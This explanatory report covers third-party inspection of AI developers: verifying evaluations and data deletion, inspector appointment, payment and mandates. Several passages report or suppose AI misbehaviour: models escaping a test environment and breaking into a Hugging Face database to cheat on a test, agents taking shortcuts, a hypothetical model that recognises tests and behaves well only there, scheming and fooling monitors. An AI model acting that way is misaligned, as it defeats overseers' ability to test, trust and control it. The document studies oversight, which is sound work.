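# Third-party inspectors at AI developers: verifying on-site evaluations and the deletion of data

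## What inspectors are asked to check, and why from the inside

In a third-party inspection of an AI developer, people from outside the company work on its premises, check specified claims it has made, and report what they find. These *inspectors* have a written mandate. The *inspected party* is the company or state whose facility, models or records they check. Inspection is one kind of verification, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The board lists human-led audits alongside software records that are hard to falsify, mechanisms inside the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors carry out human-led audits but also draw on the other three methods. Since 2026, inspections have used *embedded evaluators*, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for weeks or months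 with access to internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both have such programmes.

### Two claims, seen from outside

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, makes two claims about its newest model: that the model passed the agreed test, and that the company has deleted certain logs. The test measures skill at breaking into computer systems. The logs come from a training run on data that Larkfield had no right to keep.

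A trained model consists of *weights*, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Developers save copies during training, each called a *checkpoint*, so "this model" could mean any of dozens of files. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A *log* is a stored record of what a system did, such as the training jobs it ran, the prompts it received or the files it copied.

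Suppose a remote tester, who can send prompts to Larkfield's model over the internet and read the answers, repeats the agreed test and gets the same score. That is some evidence, but it doesn't show whether the weights behind the interface are the ones Larkfield tested, whether Larkfield had trained the model on the test questions, or how many failures came before the pass. The tester also can't see whether the original test environment worked as intended, and such environments sometimes fail. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases in which models had reached real systems outside the test. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact, two had noticed nothing. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* draws the lesson that every evaluation should leave a record of which version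 ran, in which configuration, and who approved it.

A score also doesn't show how the model got it. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that anyone assessing an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) has to study the whole run, because agents take shortcuts. Larkfield's announcement contains the score but not the details of the run, which are in the log.

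A remote tester cannot check the claim that the logs were deleted. The logs were stored on disks, in backups, and perhaps on an engineer's laptop, and prompting the model gives no access to any of these. If the model recited a passage from the logs, that would suggest it had been trained on them, but it would not show whether the logs still exist.

An inspector can check more on the premises than from outside, mostly for practical reasons like file access. The inspector can compute a *hash* of the tested checkpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice a changed file gives a different one. If the file that Larkfield serves to customers has the same hash, its weights are the ones that were tested. The inspector can also read the test log, ask the engineer why the first four runs are missing, and look at the backup system.

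METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a small real example of an on-site investigation. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent six days in all on OpenAI's premises to form their own view of how OpenAI's agents had come to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content.

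### Inspectors and the other people who check

Several kinds of people already check AI developers, and four questions separate them.

| | Who appoints them? | What do they see? | What may they publish? | What can they order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | The developer's management | Most internal systems | What management approves | Only what management delegates |
| Contract auditor | The developer, as a paying client | What the contract lists | Usually little; the report goes to the client | Nothing |
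| Remote tester | The developer, or nobody | The model's answers | Their own results, within any non-disclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Regulator | The state | What the law lets it demand | What the law allows | Changes, fines or a halt, depending on the law |
| Inspector | Under the 2026 programmes, the developer by agreement; under a treaty, the parties to it | Systems, records and staff named in the mandate | Findings, minus what the developer may redact | Nothing, unless a law or treaty adds force |

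Choosing who evaluates an AI system usually involves a trade-off between knowledge and independence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credits in-house teams with deep knowledge of their own systems, and outside assessors with independent methods and a fresh perspective. Speakers on the subject often describe this as a spectrum. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* places internal testing teams at one end, with the most access, and a large, varied group of journalists, researchers and hackers at the other. Inspectors are meant to combine an outsider's independence with nearly as much access as an employee has.

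Remote testers have lacked the access and time they need. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, called testers' work with the leading developers "limited, precarious and often remote". NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

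AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), backed by more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations, sets out what would make an inspector more than a contract auditor working on site. Under its conditions, the developer should not own the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on the findings. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees. They should publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for a short list of interests such as security and personal privacy. Actual arrangements do not match any single row of the table. For example, Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs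 a joint business group with it.

None of the letter's conditions gives an evaluator the power to stop anything. An inspector's influence depends on the report and who reads it, so the right to publish matters much more for an inspector than for a regulator. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has opened an inquiry into the whole industry and can demand documents without a company's consent.

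### "It happened" and "it does not exist"

Larkfield's two claims differ in logical form, which determines how much an inspector can honestly sign. "Larkfield ran the test" is a positive claim, and one good piece of evidence can establish it, such as a log of the run, a matching hash, or a repeat that gives the same result. "No copy of the logs exists" is a negative claim about every place where a copy could be, so no single observation can establish it, although finding one copy would refute it.

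Suppose Larkfield has 400 places where a copy could be stored, and the inspector has time to search 300 of them, chosen at random. The chance of missing a single surviving copy is 1 − 300/400, or one in four. That figure assumes the list of places is complete. The inspector will never select a drive that isn't on the list, however many places they search. Comparing hashes helps only in part, because an exact copy has the same hash as the original but a compressed or encrypted copy does not.

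*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the basic challenges of verifying agreements about AI. It applies well beyond deletion, because claims that sound positive often include a negative one. For example, "the model passed" is informative only if Larkfield did not run the test twenty times and keep the best result.

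The safety claims that embedded evaluators now examine have the same trouble. Apollo Research is a company that tests models for *scheming*, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should set out to verify or falsify a developer's stated claims, and its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four that a developer must be able to make:

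1. Training did not reward subversion, that is, attempts by a model to undermine the developer's means of aligning and controlling it.
2. Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. To support a claim that a model "never attempted" something during internal deployment, someone has to search the records of everything it did inside the company, and the result is only as good as the records and the search. Inspectors can honestly report only that they searched certain records by a certain method and found no attempt. Even that requires access, which Apollo and OpenAI were openly disputing in early December 2026,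 according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

### Openness against secrecy

If Larkfield could publish its weights, training data and logs, an inspector would be much less necessary. It has reasons not to, some of them good. Competitors would copy its methods, thieves would take the weights, and the logs may hold customers' private conversations. Outside evaluators have secrets too. If they hand over their test questions, the next model may be trained on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore treat privacy as something each side owes the other.

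An inspector can look at a developer's secrets and report only the conclusion. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for this approach and distinguishes diffuse secrets from concentrated ones, which helps in deciding what to show. Diffuse secrets, such as training data, are valuable in bulk, so an inspector who works on the developer's own machines, with tight limits on what can leave them, takes away little of value. A concentrated secret, such as a trick in the training algorithm, can be described in two sentences, and network controls can't stop an inspector from remembering it. The usual protection for these secrets is a non-disclosure agreement.

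Apollo points out that financial auditors and security firms routinely see comparable secrets. The comparison shows that such access is feasible, but it slightly overstates the safeguards. Courts and professional bodies have long experience in holding auditors accountable for leaks, whereas evaluators told NPR that their field has no standards for how they work with the companies they assess.

The arrangement also has a drawback. Readers of the report cannot see the evidence, so they have to trust the inspector instead of Larkfield. It helps somewhat if the report discloses what is missing. METR's report on the OpenAI incident, for example, opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

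### Why a test of the final model comes too late

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argues that such testing cannot support a serious safety assessment, and gives three reasons.

One reason to inspect from the inside is that some of the worst harm may come during internal deployment. In July 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried*, OpenAI disclosed that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, along with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a Hugging Face database to cheat on the test. Nobody outside OpenAI could have tested a final checkpoint of the unreleased model, because the model had not reached that stage.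 Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

Apollo's next reason is that risk depends on the company as much as on the model. Inspectors can't learn by testing the weights whether Larkfield's monitoring covers every internal use, or what staff do when an alarm goes off, because both depend on Larkfield's procedures.

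The remaining reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes a hypothetical model that recognises the test inputs and sends them to a sub-component that answers harmlessly, while keeping its full abilities for everything else. This model would always pass, so passing the test proves nothing about other inputs without some further assumption. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Apollo argued that auditors should look inside a model as well as at its inputs and outputs. By May 2026, Apollo was citing evaluation awareness as a reason for deeper access.

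Earlier checkpoints might help here. By the reasoning of Apollo's July essay, a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and its reasoning is too obscure to follow. A partly trained model may not yet meet both conditions. A bad tendency could also appear midway through training and then disappear, either because training removed it or because training taught the model to hide it. Someone who sees only the final checkpoint cannot tell which happened.

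The July incidents establish the point about internal deployment without any theory of scheming, but the point about earlier checkpoints is a conjecture. Apollo says it is very uncertain about it and allows that scheming could emerge without being detectable at any stage. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks for the sake of some long-term goal. Apollo also has a stake in the answer because it intends to perform, and perhaps sell, these assessments. Still, checking earlier has an advantage for developers, since inspectors can work alongside training and need not delay a release. For Larkfield, this means that "this model passed" should come with a checkpoint, a date, and an account of what staff were doing with the model before that date.

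### Within one country, and between rivals

Inspection happens, or might happen, in two different settings. In the first, the developer and the inspector are in the same country and answer to the same courts, employees can go to the press or the authorities, and a regulator may back the inspector. The main suspicion is that Larkfield may skew its results for commercial reasons, to keep a launch date. Even in this setting, inspection currently depends largely on goodwill. NPR reports that American developers have pledged at the White House to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them.

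Rival states, chiefly the United States and China, have no common court. Harack and colleagues describe a Prover, who tries to show that it is keeping an agreement, and a Verifier, who weighs the available evidence. Under many agreements, each state would have to play both roles. A Verifier can use satellites and spies to find a data centre or its power supply without the Prover's help. These methods cannot reliably show what the chips inside are computing, so the Prover has to cooperate for most claims about AI to be verified.

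Secrecy is also a harder problem here. The Verifier fears that there is a hidden facility, and the Prover fears that the inspector is a spy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal strategic information. The Board finds checks inside the hardware especially attractive where no third party has everyone's trust. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Until then, a rival government would have to rely heavily on people to check Larkfield's two claims, and it would give little weight to a certificate from inspectors picked by Larkfield's own government.

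## Choosing, appointing and paying inspectors

How far to trust an inspector depends partly on who chooses the inspector and who pays. Larkfield could hire inspectors by contract, as developers do now. Its government could instead license the inspectors Larkfield may hire, an international body could send its own staff, or a rival state could send its own officials.

### Appointment by contract

A developer can appoint inspectors quickly by contract because this needs no new law. Its staff also usually cooperate more with an inspector the company invited than with one sent by a court. Anthropic took on embedded evaluators before any law required it to. Its chief executive now wants a law on the subject, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

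Evaluators who need a developer's invitation, though, usually hope to be invited back, which puts pressure on them even if no developer ever threatens them. Evaluators tell California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

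The developer also decides what counts as an inspector. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the developers' White House pledge of 29 September 2026 doesn't define who qualifies as an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Larkfield could keep the pledge by hiring the firm that designed its safety controls and asking it to assess two of them. This loophole matters even though Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who can be an assessor.

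### Appointment by licence: Congress and California

A government can narrow the developer's choice by licensing inspectors. The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought forward in July. It would create two kinds of outside checker:

- **Compliance auditors.** A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. These auditors need proven competence but no licence.
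- **Independent verification organisations (IVOs).** A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also retain an IVO, which judges whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. An IVO needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

To get a licence, an applicant submits its methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry, and must revoke the licence if the IVO loses that independence, departs seriously from its plan or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded. It keeps the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, so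 reporting problems is in its own interest.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this model, praises the bill for making competing verifiers accountable for how well their work holds up. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that the bill licenses specialists instead of writing technical standards into law. But verifiers would be less accountable than Fathom suggests. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The main way to discipline an IVO would therefore be to revoke its licence, which an official may hesitate to do when there are only three in the country.

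Licensing inspectors also leaves Larkfield to choose which one it hires. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes of bond rating, where sellers could shop for the rating they wanted before the 2008 crash. US regulators had formally recognised the leading rating agencies since 1975, so official approval did not prevent the shopping. The state could instead choose which licensed inspector goes to which developer. More radically, the government could do the testing itself. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a federal testing role in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

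The FRONTIER Act was referred to House committees on 23 July and has not had a vote since (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill to add audit requirements for AI that helps to build new AI, and may go ahead without Obernolte. If the present Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Frank Pallone is in line to chair the lead committee, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

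California already has two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and will write procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

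The other law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell a *covered* audit, meaning one that checks controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Registration mainly lets the public look an auditor up and report misconduct, whereas designation under SB 813 means the state has judged the auditor's expertise. An executive order of 18 September brought forward the deadline for the designation criteria to 1 May 2027 and moved the register's opening into 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

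BSA, a software industry association, called a separate state scheme for IVOs premature, but California may go further. An expert panel's recommendations, published in November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), called for compulsory independent testing throughout training and deployment. CalMatters reports that the panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. These are still proposals, but *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action in January.

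Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan fears that companies will stage voluntary tests to reassure the public. Both concerns are plausible, but compulsory inspection seems better for checking a claim like Larkfield's that it deleted its logs, because a company that had secretly kept the logs would be the least likely to volunteer.

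### International inspectors, and the right to refuse them

If an international body employs the inspectors, neither rival has to accept the other's choice. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would eventually monitor compliance with agreed safeguards and pilot inspections of data centres. A permanent staff can use the same methods everywhere and gain experience. But the agency would depend on its member states for money, and those states could plant spies in it. They would probably also insist on a say in which inspectors are sent to them.

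The IAEA gives them one. Under its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, appointment takes several steps:

1. The Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. It need not give a reason for refusing.
3. The Director General designates the people whom the state has accepted.
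4. If the state objects to someone, then or at any later time, the agency proposes a replacement.

The Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that many states have adopted since 1997, reverses the default, so an inspector counts as designated unless the state objects within three months.

If a state's repeated refusals of inspectors would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, which considers "appropriate action". The standard agreement sets no limit on the number of refusals and no automatic penalty. Inspections continue in the meantime with the remaining inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, and Director General Rafael Grossi said that this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. The withdrawal closed no sites to inspectors, but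 Grossi called its effect on inspections serious. He conceded that the agreement formally permitted it.

The same tactic would probably do more damage in AI, where fewer people have the skills. Suppose an agency has 30 people who can interpret the records of a frontier training run, and a state refuses the ten best. The agency could still fill a team, but perhaps not with anyone who would notice that a run was missing. An AI agreement could limit the damage by capping refusals, treating a state's silence as consent, and settling the list of inspectors before any dispute.

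Rival states could instead inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. An official from the rival state would report to the government that most needs convincing, and would have a strong motive both to look hard and to steal information. Because a visitor could learn far more from an AI developer's training code than from the outside of a missile, Larkfield's government would heavily restrict the visit. Third countries might also discount an accusation from a competitor.

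### Who is eligible

No single profession has all the skills an inspection needs. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which Jefferson Public Radio describes, call for expertise in fields from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health, and for audits that examine incentives inside the company as well as its technology. Desai writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to test a company's controls and evidence. Checking Larkfield's two claims would require someone who can interpret an evaluation log, someone who knows storage and backup systems, and someone practised at interviewing.

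An inspector's nationality matters even within one country, because US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export. In an inspection between rivals, the host may take an inspector's nationality as evidence of loyalty, so an agency that recruits only from one side's allies will have trouble placing its staff.

Many of the best-qualified people have worked for AI companies and hold shares that they cannot yet sell, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Requiring inspectors to sell these shares first would exclude recent employees, who know the most about current practice. The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, but its list of definitions omits "financial interest". For IVOs, it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest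 rules to later regulation. Those rules should also cover shares in competitors, since an inspector who owns part of another developer could profit if Larkfield fails.

Inspectors who used to work for a developer may end up judging their own work or that of their friends. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 bars an auditing firm from assigning anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the matter under audit.

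The law is weaker on future jobs. It bars an auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the developer while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft would have continued the ban for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that provision, so an auditor could finish an audit of Larkfield on Friday and start work there on Monday. Under stricter US banking law, a senior examiner of a bank generally may not take a job there for a year after leaving the regulator. A similar *cooling-off period* would suit AI inspectors, but a year away from frontier work could set a specialist back, and an unpaid one would deter good people. The appointing body could pay them for the year.

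Long service at one developer can also make an inspector too comfortable. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for auditors of listed companies. Rotation means losing some knowledge of the company's systems, so it works better if team members leave at different times.

### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the inspector directly, and Enron is the standard example of the risk. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents as an investigation approached.

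Current AI rules only partly address this problem. SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the developer market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the results, and the FRONTIER Act has the same ban for compliance auditors. Andersen's fees did not formally depend on its verdict either, but it stood to lose the client, including the consulting work. Preventing this conflict would require a rule that stops inspectors from selling other services to the companies they inspect, which would also apply to Accenture's double role at Anthropic.

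After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could do for the companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Companies still pay their own auditors. An AI developer could set up a similar committee on its own, though its directors would still be choosing who inspects their company.

A pooled levy goes further by having developers pay for assessments without choosing the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie base their proposal on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first TÜV. In the AI version, each leading developer might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company on the capital spending of $19 billion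 to $100 billion that the proposal cites. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling.

The percentage is a rough guess. Koivula and Tlaie defend it by noting that it yields sums similar to the audit fees of large American companies, but that doesn't show how much work an AI inspection takes. Control over the money seems to matter more than where it comes from. The largest contributor to a voluntary fund can threaten to leave, which it couldn't do under a statutory levy. By law, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and none of them can withhold the money or pick a friendlier inspector.

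Public funding gives developers no financial hold over inspectors, but it ties inspection to the state's budget and pay scales. It also requires substantial spending before any inspection takes place. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of California's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. A superseded draft of the federal bill, summarised by Rep. Lori Trahan, authorised $100 million a year for a federal AI centre whose many duties included licensing. Public funding is also a problem between rival states, because each would regard inspectors paid by the other as the other's agents.

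### Shared funders and personal ties

Changing who pays does not answer the objection that evaluators and developers come from the same small circle. Some of the best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which in 2017 disclosed the personal ties behind its $30 million grant to OpenAI. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano founded the research centre that METR grew out of. Open Philanthropy later funded Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

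These ties mean that an evaluator may be judging friends, or a company in which a funder has money, though they don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding. One reply is that the field was tiny until recently, so almost anyone able to examine frontier models has studied or worked with people who build them. Another is that funders who worry about AI disasters want evaluators to find problems, which would push findings towards alarm. METR also had a stated policy, as of 2025, of taking no payment from developers for its evaluations.

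These replies partly answer the charge of buying good results. They are less likely to persuade an outsider who distrusts the whole circle. A Chinese official reading a certificate about Larkfield, for example, would have no reason to care that the inspectors meant well. Disclosing the ties lets readers take them into account. It would help more to include people from outside the circle on the team, such as a forensic accountant or a security engineer with no history in AI safety, and to give them the right to record a dissent.

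### How many inspectors

When Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Employee-level access also brings the large volume of documents that employees receive, and six people would spend most of their time keeping up with it. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news of the week. Strand was welcoming the precedent, which is compatible with Krell's objection to the size of the team.

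The bank comparison supports Krell on the number of inspectors. In 2012 the US Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that about 65 of the agency's examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. But having many examiners was not enough. That year the bank lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades, and a Senate investigation found that the examiners had received reports of breached risk limits but had not followed them up.

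Nuclear plants use far fewer inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating site, supported by visiting specialists. But a reactor changes slowly, and inspectors can check it against a detailed licence. Larkfield may change its training methods every week, and there is no equivalent licence to check them against.

A rough estimate for Larkfield can start from the work. The volumes below are invented, and anyone planning a real inspection should replace them.

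| Weekly task | Assumed volume | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading risk reviews, incident reports and test results | 100 documents, 1 hour each | 100 |
| Following training runs | 6 runs, 10 hours each | 60 |
| Designing and running evaluations | 2 evaluations, 40 hours each | 80 |
| Interviews and follow-up | 20 interviews, 2 hours each | 40 |
| Writing and checking reports | | 40 |
| **Total** | | **320** |

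After holidays, meetings and training, an inspector might have 25 hours a week for these tasks. Larkfield would then need 320 ÷ 25 = 12.8, or 13 inspectors. At an assumed $500,000 each per year, they would cost $6.5 million a year, less than the smallest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's proposal.

Six inspectors have 150 hours. If evaluations and reports take the full 120 hours allotted to them, only 30 remain for the other 200 hours of work, so the team covers 15% of it. Suppose they read a random 15 of each week's 100 documents. They then have a 15% chance of finding a problem that appears in only one document, and about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of finding one that leaves traces in ten, if any one of the ten would be enough to alert them. A small team can therefore find widespread bad practice fairly well, but it will usually miss a single important memo. Language models could do much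 of the first reading, though inspectors would be unwise to rely on the model they are inspecting.

The estimate falls sharply if the inspectors have only Larkfield's two claims to check. The new estimate allows 40 hours a week for the evaluation and 10 for writing. Searching 300 storage places at half an hour each takes 150 hours, or 25 a week over six weeks. The total is 75 hours a week, which three people can manage. Krell's objection, though strong against a team that must watch a whole company, is much weaker against one with a short list of claims to check.

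## Writing the mandate: access, interviews and the right to publish

Once a developer has chosen its inspectors, the two sides negotiate the *mandate*, the agreement that sets what inspectors may see, whom they may question and what they may publish. Even good inspectors can't make up for a poorly written mandate, and the industry has little practice writing mandates.

The current programmes date from 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at his company the same day. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on minimum conditions. The signatories welcomed similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

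### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. No other evaluator has this much access. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio works on those terms, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, but they may challenge the redactions in public. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights.

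OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will check whether models could covertly work against their developer, using the four claims about subversion that it published in October. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR has also agreed in outline to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own safety evaluations after training are good enough. In 2027, it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

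The remaining organisation, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and although the work is useful, it should not count as an inspection.

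### Scope

The scope clause lists the claims that inspectors will check. A usable clause gives the hash of the checkpoint, the version of the test, the date of the run and the pass mark, and it names the training run whose logs Larkfield says it has deleted. "Whether Larkfield tested its model properly" would be too vague.

At OpenAI, Apollo has fixed claims to check and may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). METR decides for itself what to look for and how to test the model, but only within the one training run. Fixed claims are easier for readers to follow because each one should get an answer, but a free search is better for finding failures that nobody thought to list.

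Under either kind of scope, inspectors can miss a problem that lies just outside it. Suppose Larkfield's mandate covers records from 1 March onwards, and the disputed training run ended on 20 February. The inspectors could search for months and truthfully report finding no logs from that run. A mandate should therefore let inspectors follow evidence past the agreed limits, or at least let them publish that the evidence led past those limits and that the developer stopped them. Apollo has part of this protection, since its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

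The scope of an inspection also depends on who the inspectors are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. A developer has good reason to vet people who will read its source code, but if it can refuse them without explanation, it can remove the most capable inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA's.

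### Systems and premises

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, under the strictest physical terms of the year. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. These rules make theft harder, but they also let the company see which files interest its visitors, and few employees will criticise their employer in front of an escort.

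The extent of inspectors' access to the system matters more than who accompanies them. METR said in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code, including training code, and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI has since acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed, Mother Jones reports.

Apollo can consult code, training data, some training records and intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. That promise would be hard to enforce. For example, a record showing that a model learned to fool a monitor would be embarrassing, but it would also reveal how the monitor works, so OpenAI could cite security in good faith.

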